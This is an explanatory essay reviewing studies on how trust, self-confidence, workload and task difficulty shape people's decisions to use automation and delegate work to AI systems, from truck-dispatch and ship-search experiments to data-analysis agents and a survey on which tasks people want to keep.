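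Suppose a pilot has to make 100 fuel adjustments while answering radio messages, and a correct adjustment is worth as much as an answered message. She manages fuel more accurately than the automation, but doing it by hand makes her miss messages.

| How she manages the fuel | Correct adjustments | Extra messages missed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Automation, unchecked | 85 | 0 | 85 |
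| Automation, every adjustment checked | 97 | 17 | 80 |

She should use the automation without checking it. Someone who scored only the fuel adjustments would call this misuse, because she would have made 10 fewer fuel mistakes by hand. But if one fuel mistake did as much harm as five missed messages, she should use the automation and check it, because the total harm would equal 32 missed messages, compared with 45 by hand and 75 with unchecked automation.

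A person who distrusts an aid expects less from it and may also spend more time watching it. Colleen Patton reviewed research on this in her 2023 dissertation at Colorado State University, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −.31, but this came from only three results, in samples of 35 and 6 people. In two other studies, people looked at the automated task less when they were busier, even though their trust had stayed the same in one study and fallen in the other. They may have looked less because checking would have taken time from their other work.

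Deciding whether to use an aid also takes effort. Patton cites research in which people who were offered several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In another study, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners, perhaps because switching had become easier for them.

### Riley's theory of reliance

Victor Riley defined reliance as the probability that an operator will use the automation. In his theory, reliance depends on influences such as workload, risk and fatigue, as well as trust and self-confidence. These factors can affect one another. For example, a tired operator may want help and also have less confidence in her own work.

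Riley tested parts of the theory in the 1990s with students and pilots who could choose whether to use automation. According to Patton, Riley found that task difficulty did not affect the choice, and that people who performed worse by hand did not use the automation more. Self-confidence did influence use, but it was a poor measure of competence.

The students kept manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy, so they were not mainly trying to save effort. They may have enjoyed doing the work, or thought they were doing it well. Either reason could outweigh the effort in a short experiment, but perhaps not over a long shift.

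Other early results suggested that difficulty had little effect. Harris and colleagues found none in 1995, and in de Vries and colleagues' route-planning experiment, people who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use the automatic planner. But Harris and colleagues had only 10 participants, and Riley varied too many things at once to separate their effects easily. If a harder task leads some people to delegate it and others to do it themselves, these opposite reactions can also cancel out in the average. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that large individual differences and interactions between these factors make use difficult to predict.

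People usually depend more on an aid that is always present as the task gets harder. Patton therefore ran three experiments to test whether difficulty also affects the decision to switch an aid on.

### Dispatching trucks while matching barcodes

In the first experiment, about 150 undergraduates did two tasks at once. On one side of the screen, a truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill with packages, and the student had three seconds after that to click a button to dispatch it. On the other side, the student had four seconds to match a package's four-letter code to one of four options. The automation displayed "DISPATCH" in large red letters when it classified the truck as full, but the student still had to click. Over 15 trucks, it missed one full truck and gave one false alarm.

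Patton made the barcode task harder by using letters that looked alike, such as O, Q and C. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at matching and from 63% to 57% at dispatching trucks. Students also rated their workload slightly higher, at 3.55 compared with 3.33 on a five-point scale. They had tried each version with and without the automation before choosing whether to use the automation for another block.

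The effort rule predicts that participants would use the automation more when the barcodes were harder, because watching the truck then took attention they needed for the barcodes. But the shares who turned it on, 60% and 55%, did not differ reliably. Participants' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand hardly changed, so they may not have noticed that the harder barcodes were hurting their performance with the trucks. The increase in workload was also small, and a larger one might have changed their choices.

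Trust and self-confidence were more closely related to use. Students who never chose the automation had far more confidence in themselves than trust in it, and the difference was smallest among those who chose it both times. However, Patton collected these ratings after the students had chosen and worked through the block, so using the automation may have affected their trust and self-confidence, as well as being affected by them.

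Students who did one block of the task by hand and then one with the automation used the automation more, when given the choice, than students who did the blocks in the opposite order. Patton suggests that working by hand first made the benefit of the automation more noticeable. But both groups may have tended to keep working the way they just had, as Lee and Moray's plant operators did.

### Finding a hostile ship

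The second experiment varied the difficulty of the automated task itself. Fifty people recruited online moved a ship around a screen while 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships moved at the same time. One of these was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its movements. After at least six moves, the participant had to say which ship was hostile and what it was doing. The aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow or red. After practice, four blocks with the aid and four without it, participants could choose whether to use it on eight more trials.

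Participants were right 26% of the time without the aid and 43% with it. Averaged across both conditions, accuracy fell from 46% with five ships to 24% with twenty. Participants used the aid on 52% of trials with five ships and 63% with twenty. This difference was statistically significant, but an earlier test of all four difficulty levels had found no reliable difference, so it is only weak evidence that difficulty affected how often people used the aid.

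The aid also got worse as the number of ships grew. By the end of a trial, it highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with five ships but only 62% with twenty, including trials in which it also highlighted other ships. People therefore needed more help when the task was harder but had a less reliable aid, which could have limited any increase in use.

As in Riley's experiments, people who did worse by hand were no more likely to use the aid (the correlation was .007). People whose accuracy improved most with the aid used it slightly more, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Participants saw whether each answer was right, but after a wrong answer, they didn't learn which ship had been hostile or whether the aid had highlighted it. They may therefore have found it hard to tell how much the aid was helping.

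### Trying to change how hard the task seemed

People can only respond to difficulty they notice, so Patton designed a third experiment to change how hard the task seemed without changing the task. All 86 participants looked for a hostile ship among 15, but half had first worked with 2 ships and half with 28. Patton expected those who started with 2 ships to find 15 harder than the others did, and so to use the aid more.

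The attempt to change perceived difficulty did not work. Participants who had started with 2 ships rated the difficulty of the 15-ship task at 3.97 out of 5, and those who had started with 28 rated it at 4.15. Use of the aid did not differ reliably between the groups either, but since perceived difficulty had not changed, the experiment could not show whether changing it would affect use.

Changing the actual number of ships had a much clearer effect. Everyone could choose the aid when there were 15 ships, and each group could also choose it at its starting number.

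| Measure | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Perceived workload (1–5) | 2.59 | 3.15 | 3.23 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | +0.97 | +1.18 |
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and did not change reliably after that. Perceived difficulty, perceived workload and the gap between trust and self-confidence followed a similar pattern, so the averages alone cannot show which of them affected use.

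Patton used a regression to separate them. With all the measures included, more ships predicted more use, and higher self-confidence predicted less. Perceived workload, perceived difficulty and trust did not predict use. According to the dissertation's abstract, perceived workload influenced use. The averages in the table fit that claim, but the regression does not support it.

The coefficients imply that each extra ship multiplied the odds of using the aid by about 1.06, so going from 2 ships to 15 slightly more than doubled them. Self-confidence also fell by 0.88 points between these conditions, which would raise the odds by about half. By this rough estimate, the two changes together would increase use from 45% to about 73%, close to the 78% that Patton observed. A harder task therefore seems to have increased use partly by making people less sure of themselves and partly in other ways.

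Perceived workload could still affect use, because a single rating on a five-point scale is less precise than a count of ships, and when two measures rise together, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the more precise one. This explanation is less convincing because perceived workload also failed to predict use when Patton left out the number of ships and kept trust and self-confidence.

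The gap between trust and self-confidence had a correlation of .32 with use, so it accounted for about 10% of the variation. Self-confidence alone correlated almost as strongly with use, at −.28. That 10% is far below the percentages Lee reported for the pasteurization plant, but his equation also included earlier use and each operator's leaning.

Participants in the ship experiments had no other task. An aid could make the search easier but couldn't free them for other work, so these experiments can't show whether busy people delegate to make time for another task. The warehouse experiment is closer to that situation, and difficulty made no reliable difference in it.

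### Army aviators with four tasks at once

More recently, in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators several tasks they could hand over to automation. The aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average, used a joystick and mouse to monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to be 70% reliable and two with it set to 90%.

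The researchers recorded three kinds of behaviour. Delegation meant turning on automation for a task without a prompt. Compliance meant turning it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell below a set level. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on. With a single measure of use, the researchers could not have distinguished an aviator who planned to hand over a task from one who did so only after falling behind.

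Seventeen aviators each completed four trials, so each task could be delegated 68 times. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so delegating them probably frees more time for other work than delegating communications or system monitoring, which need only occasional responses.

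Compliance depended on workload instead. Average workload ratings were 20.8 when aviators followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. This fits the effort rule, since help is worth more to someone struggling to keep up. But aviators gave their ratings at intervals during the trial, so switching on and monitoring the automation could have added to the workload they reported.

Delegation predicted a larger increase in reliance than compliance did (coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193). Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep automation on for longer when they have chosen it themselves. Timing may also explain the difference. An aviator can delegate at the start of a trial, but a prompt appears only after her performance has dropped, leaving less time for the automation to run.

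Aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to people with so much else to do. This would be sensible if the attention saved outweighed the extra mistakes. But the aviators may not have noticed the difference. They had only about ten minutes with each version, and the researchers varied reliability by changing how quickly and closely the automation did its work.

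The order of easy and hard periods did not affect use either, but this was not a strong test of workload because both sequences mixed easy and hard periods and had similar average difficulty (6 and 7.2). One sequence had difficulty levels of 3, 9, 6, 9 and 3, and the other had 9, 3, 9, 6 and 9.

Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted their use of it. But with 17 people, a correlation between a trait and behaviour must be about .48 to be statistically significant. The average correlation between trust and use in Patton's review was about .15, which this study would almost certainly have missed. The researchers also did not measure self-confidence, so they could not test whether how aviators compared themselves with the machine predicted use better than trust did.

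### Better performance without feeling less busy

Aviators who used the automation more also performed better. Each additional 10% of a five-minute trial spent using it, about 30 seconds, was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. If the relationship were linear, scores would be about 10.6 points higher with constant automation than with none. But the aviators chose how much to use it, so some of the difference in scores might reflect other differences between the people or trials with high and low use.

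The aviators' perceived workload did not fall as they used the automation more; the estimated effect was close to zero (p = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, so they still had work to do after delegating a task. In the effort rule, this monitoring is the effort of checking, which can offset much of the effort saved by delegating.

The aviators may also have spent the time they saved on their other tasks. Someone who hands over tracking and then answers more radio calls can get more done while staying as busy as before. This would explain why the researchers found that delegation improved scores but didn't lower workload ratings.

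A third possibility is that delegation did reduce workload but the comparison hid it. Suppose one aviator's workload would be 30 without automation and falls to 20 when she turns it on. Another aviator's workload is already 20, so he leaves it off. Their ratings are the same, so automation appears to make no difference, although it reduced the first aviator's workload by a third. This is a concern here because aviators were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was high.

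Researchers could check this by switching the automation on for randomly chosen periods and comparing workload ratings with those from periods of manual control. They could then use eye-tracking records, which Ranes and colleagues collected but did not analyse in this report, to see whether aviators spent the time they saved watching the automation or doing their other tasks.

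## Handing questions and work to AI systems

The students in Oklahoma only had to learn how often the contrast detector was right about soldiers. A general-purpose AI system such as ChatGPT can check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about a photograph in a single conversation, and it may be much better at some of these tasks than at others. People therefore have to compare their own ability with the system's for each task, and for each item if its accuracy varies within a task.

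Suppose a person is right 70% of the time at each of three tasks, while the AI is right 30% of the time at the first, 60% at the second and 90% at the third. If she judges the AI by its average of 60%, she will do everything herself and get 70% right. She will get about 77% right if she judges each task separately and delegates only the third.

### One AI with three levels of accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 US adults an AI with exactly these three accuracies. Participants took part online and did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order:

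- In grammar checking, they judged whether a sentence was correct. The AI was right on 30% of the sentences.
- In travel planning, they put together a one-day itinerary. The AI was right on 60% of these.
- In picture questions, they answered questions that combined a photograph with everyday knowledge. The AI was right on 90%.

The figure for grammar is very low for a choice between two answers, since tossing a coin would be right half the time.

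The researchers scripted the AI's answers in advance instead of using a live model. This kept the AI's accuracy fixed and means the findings don't depend on the quirks of one product. But the researchers tested each accuracy level on only one task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from the effect of the task.

Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could do the task correctly and how likely the AI was to get the next item right. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer, and their own if they had given one, and gave both ratings again. So participants had always rated both themselves and the AI shortly before choosing. In Patton's warehouse experiment, people rated their trust and self-confidence only after they had chosen.

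### How belief and self-confidence affected delegation

Biswas and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each rating changes the odds of delegating. The coefficients below are for a rise from 0 to 100 on the scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Rating | Considered alone | With the other rating included |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the AI's accuracy | +1.67 (0.32) | +1.85 (0.31) |
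| Self-confidence | −1.08 (0.32) | −1.47 (0.33) |

When each factor was considered separately, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 18%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 10%.

Self-confidence was more strongly related to delegation once the analysis accounted for belief in the AI, probably because people who rated themselves highly also tended to rate the AI highly. Someone who rates both at 90 is more self-confident than someone who rates both at 50, but has no more reason to keep the task.

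Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI's accuracy the dominant driver of delegation. When people's ratings of the AI's accuracy and of their own ability are both included, the AI coefficient is larger in size by only 0.38, a difference that could easily be chance. If perceived utility is simply the first rating minus the second, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and these results are compatible with that.

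The comparison still explained only part of people's choices. By these estimates, a person who delegates half the time when she rates the AI and herself equally would delegate about 41% of the time if she rated the AI 20 points lower than herself and about 59% of the time if she rated it 20 points higher. If she always picked the option she thought more accurate, those figures would be 0% and 100%. Some of the gap may come from careless ratings, and some from personal leanings like those of Lee and Moray's plant operators. People who trusted automation in general delegated somewhat more than others who had the same belief in this AI.

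Self-confidence before the first item of a task did not significantly predict delegation (coefficient −0.23, standard error 0.62). This is weak evidence that it had no effect, because there was only one such choice per task and the plausible range, about −1.4 to +1.0, includes the overall figure of −1.08. A clear result would still be useful, because the first choice is the only one that earlier choices in the same task cannot have influenced. After that, someone who answers a question herself and gets it right may become more confident and also keep answering out of habit, in which case her confidence would predict her choices without causing them.

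Participants were also more willing to delegate itineraries (about twice the odds) and picture questions (about three times the odds) than grammar when they thought the AI was equally accurate. Effort might explain this for itineraries, which take more work than judging one sentence. But the comparison did not control for self-confidence, so people may have felt less able to do the other two tasks well.

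### Expectations carried from one task to the next

When participants finished one task with a high opinion of the AI, they tended to expect more of it in the next. Each extra 10 points in their rating of the AI at the end of one task went with an extra 3 to 4 points at the start of another.

Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated and a rational person would start afresh. That standard seems too strict, because the participants did not know how the researchers had set the AI's accuracy, and someone who knows little about a system can reasonably take good work on one task as a sign that it will do well on another.

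The 3 to 4 points are also an overestimate of how much experience carried over. Some people rate any AI highly, so their ratings are high in both tasks even if they learn nothing from the first. When the researchers looked only at how each person's ratings changed between tasks, the figure fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Another of their analyses gives better evidence, because the order of the tasks was random. For every 10-point increase in the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, participants expected it to be about 0.9 points more accurate on the next. This effect is real but small. The AI was 60 points more accurate at answering picture questions than at checking grammar, but having just seen it do the first instead of the second would raise expectations by only about 5 points.

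Within a task, participants changed their ratings of the AI in the right direction after each answer, but only by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. To calculate the ideal change, the researchers asked participants in advance how they would rate the AI if its next answer was right and if it was wrong, which indicates how firmly they held their opinion.

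In an invented example, someone expects an AI to be right about 70% of sentences, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. She then sees it get three out of ten right. She should lower her estimate to 50%, but if she learns at half the ideal rate, she will lower it only to 60%. If she thinks she would be right 55% of the time herself, she will keep delegating to an AI that is right 30% of the time. People may learn faster than this, though, because their answers to hypothetical questions are imprecise, which would make their learning look slower than it was.

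### Delegating images one at a time

Biswas and colleagues' participants chose item by item but rated their confidence only for the task as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether people knew which items they would get wrong. An earlier study, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), tested this directly by having people and an AI classify the same images and letting each hand images to the other.

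The working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019) describes two main experiments with 902 people. The researchers took 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. For each picture, participants chose between ten possible labels, such as different breeds of dog, and saw example pictures for each label. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition program published in 2016. It gives each label a score that can be used to estimate how likely the label is to be correct.

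The AI classified images better than people did. When it kept the images it was sure of and passed the others to a person, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the person was a poor classifier. When people did the delegating, the combined results were no better than the AI's alone. The published abstract makes the stronger claim that people did not benefit from delegating at all. The summary of *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a talk on the experiments, instead reports that people could improve by delegating but still did no better than the AI alone.

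Algorithm aversion, or dislike of the AI, doesn't explain why people refused its help. In the main experiments they got no feedback, so they had little chance to be put off by its mistakes. The researchers also taught some participants to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. These participants followed the rule consistently, but their results improved only slightly.

The rule is attractive because a person can follow it without knowing how good the AI is. Handing over an image she would have got wrong can't lower the score, however bad the AI is. But the rule depends on her feeling uncertain about those images. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people lacked "metaknowledge", the ability to assess their own knowledge. They were sometimes sure of wrong answers and unsure of right ones, and on hard images their sense of difficulty often didn't match the real difficulty.

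An invented example shows why this matters more than average confidence. Three people each classify 70 of 100 images correctly on their own, and each knows her accuracy is 70%. Each delegates the 30 images she feels least sure about to an AI that classifies 80% of any set correctly.

| How well she recognises her mistakes | Would-be mistakes among the 30 she delegates | Correct on the 70 she keeps | Correct by the AI | Total correct |
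|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 9 | 49 | 24 | 73 |
| Fairly well | 15 | 55 | 24 | 79 |
| Perfectly | 30 | 70 | 24 | 94 |

The AI alone would get 80 right. All three people accurately judge their own ability and the AI's, and all delegate the same number of images, but their scores differ by up to 21 images. The second person identifies half of her mistakes and still scores just below the AI. All three would appear perfectly calibrated on a measure that compares only average confidence with average accuracy, like the one in Caplin and colleagues' face experiment.

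The AI's scores gave it the information that people lacked. Suppose it hands a person the 20 images with the lowest scores, of which it would have got only 8 right. A person who gets half of them right adds two correct answers. So even poor performers could help, because they only had to beat the AI on the images where it was weakest. An AI with uninformative scores would delegate as badly as people did.

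Image-recognition programs have changed a great deal since 2016, so the difference in accuracy between people and the AI in this experiment is a poor guide to current systems. The finding about people's judgement may hold for longer, because how well someone recognises her own mistakes doesn't depend on which program she is working with. However, the number of correct answers she loses through poor self-knowledge varies with the program's accuracy. If the AI in the example were right on 99% of images, the person who delegates at random would get about 79 right, 20 fewer than if she handed over everything. Even perfect self-knowledge would gain her less than one image over the AI alone, so she would do best to hand over every image.

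### Handing over a data-analysis job

AI agents, which carry out several steps of work by themselves, make the comparison harder still. A person who asks an agent to analyse data delegates dozens of decisions at once, and may not notice that some of them were decisions. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large US technology company analyse data using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in agent mode, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers.

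Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions included a note that the data did not record who had left. Someone who gives the whole job to the agent will typically get a circular solution. For instance, the agent might label people who work long hours as likely to leave, then predict that label from their working hours. The prototype appears to be more than 90% accurate but provides no information about who will leave.

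Before the session, participants answered two questions about their trust in AI for data science and two about how comfortable they were with delegating such work to it. Those with higher combined scores were more confident in the output afterwards, with a correlation of .68, and felt more engaged and satisfied. Two researchers, with the help of an AI model, also graded how complete the work was and whether its reasoning was valid, but participants' combined scores were not significantly related to either grade.

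We would expect this if people who trust AI start out confident instead of gaining confidence by checking the work, but twenty people are too few to establish that. The true correlation between trust and confidence could plausibly be anywhere from about .35 to .85. The researchers could grade validity for only 17 participants. In a group that small, a correlation below about .48 is not statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. More trusting participants also reported more expertise in data science (a correlation of .51), which may account for some of their confidence.

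Other results make it more plausible that participants' confidence didn't reflect how much they had checked. Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 built a circular one. None of the 11 noticed, although four were experts by the study's measure. One designer sent the agent only two messages, the first containing the whole task description. He got a complete piece of work, but didn't realise that the data lacked the crucial information and couldn't explain how the model worked.

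Participants who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood the prototype better (a correlation of .73) but finished less of it (−.59). They had half an hour for an assessment that job applicants normally had several days to complete, so anyone who stopped to check could hardly finish. Whether a participant finished the prototype was therefore a poor sign of whether delegating was the right choice.

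People did not reliably report how much they delegate. On a five-point scale of human involvement, the 12 less expert participants rated themselves about one point higher on average than the researchers did after watching them. Experts' self-ratings were close to the researchers' on average. Participants were rating their usual work, so some ratings may accurately describe how they work when they know the subject better.

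One participant's case shows why trust alone can't predict delegation. She was a designer with little data science experience and had the lowest trust score in the study, but she still relied on the agent because she couldn't do the work without it. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she said. She apparently thought poorly of the agent but even more poorly of her own ability at this task, so the agent's perceived utility was positive. Afterwards she gave the lowest possible rating for confidence in the result.

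Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. All participants worked for the same company, did the same task and used the same agent, and they rated their own expertise. A newer model might avoid the circular solution, and participants who trusted its output would then be justified in their confidence, but they couldn't have known that without checking.

### What people want to keep doing themselves

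A person may also want to keep a task that an AI would do well. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks that people might still want to do, whereas the coupon experiments concerned work that was already finished. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 everyday tasks, such as booking travel, writing a journal or managing a budget.

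Respondents imagined an AI system that could do the task completely, and said how much of it they would want the system to do, from none to all. This wording partly removes reliability as a consideration, which makes other reasons for their choices easier to see, but people may choose differently when they have a working system to use.

Respondents wanted AI to do the most in travel and communication and the least in mental health and emotional support. In that last area, 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel. Overall, 15% of answers favoured handing over the entire task.

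Trust in the AI had the strongest relationship with these preferences. On a scale from 0 to 4, people wanted about 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust, with other factors held constant. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling had a much weaker relationship, with people wanting about 0.08 points less automation for each extra point of worry. From the lowest to the highest score, the difference was about 1.9 points for trust and 0.3 points for worry.

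Fulfilment has a small effect, but the effect appeared among people who trusted the AI equally, so distrust of the AI doesn't explain it. Making the AI more reliable would not remove this reason for doing a task oneself. For example, someone who keeps a journal to understand her own feelings gains nothing from an AI that writes better entries.

Concern about privacy had almost no relationship with how much automation people wanted once the researchers controlled for trust and the other factors. Privacy may still matter to people, because someone who expects an AI company to misuse her data may say that she doesn't trust its AI, and the researchers would then have counted her concern as a lack of trust.

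The survey can't test perceived utility because Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both to do each task, but not how well respondents thought they could do it themselves. Self-confidence may therefore explain part of the result for fulfilment, since people often enjoy things they are good at. The researchers also gave people who wanted little or no automation a list of possible reasons, including enjoyment, the consequences of mistakes and the personal nature of the task, but they do not report how many chose each one. Those figures would show most directly how often people reject automation for reasons other than reliability.

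Many respondents wanted to hand over part of a task and keep the rest. Among those who wanted some automation, about two thirds described help or collaboration in their own words, about half described the AI doing the work, and a quarter described both. One wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this wish to keep the final decision, but only about 9% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or some other control.
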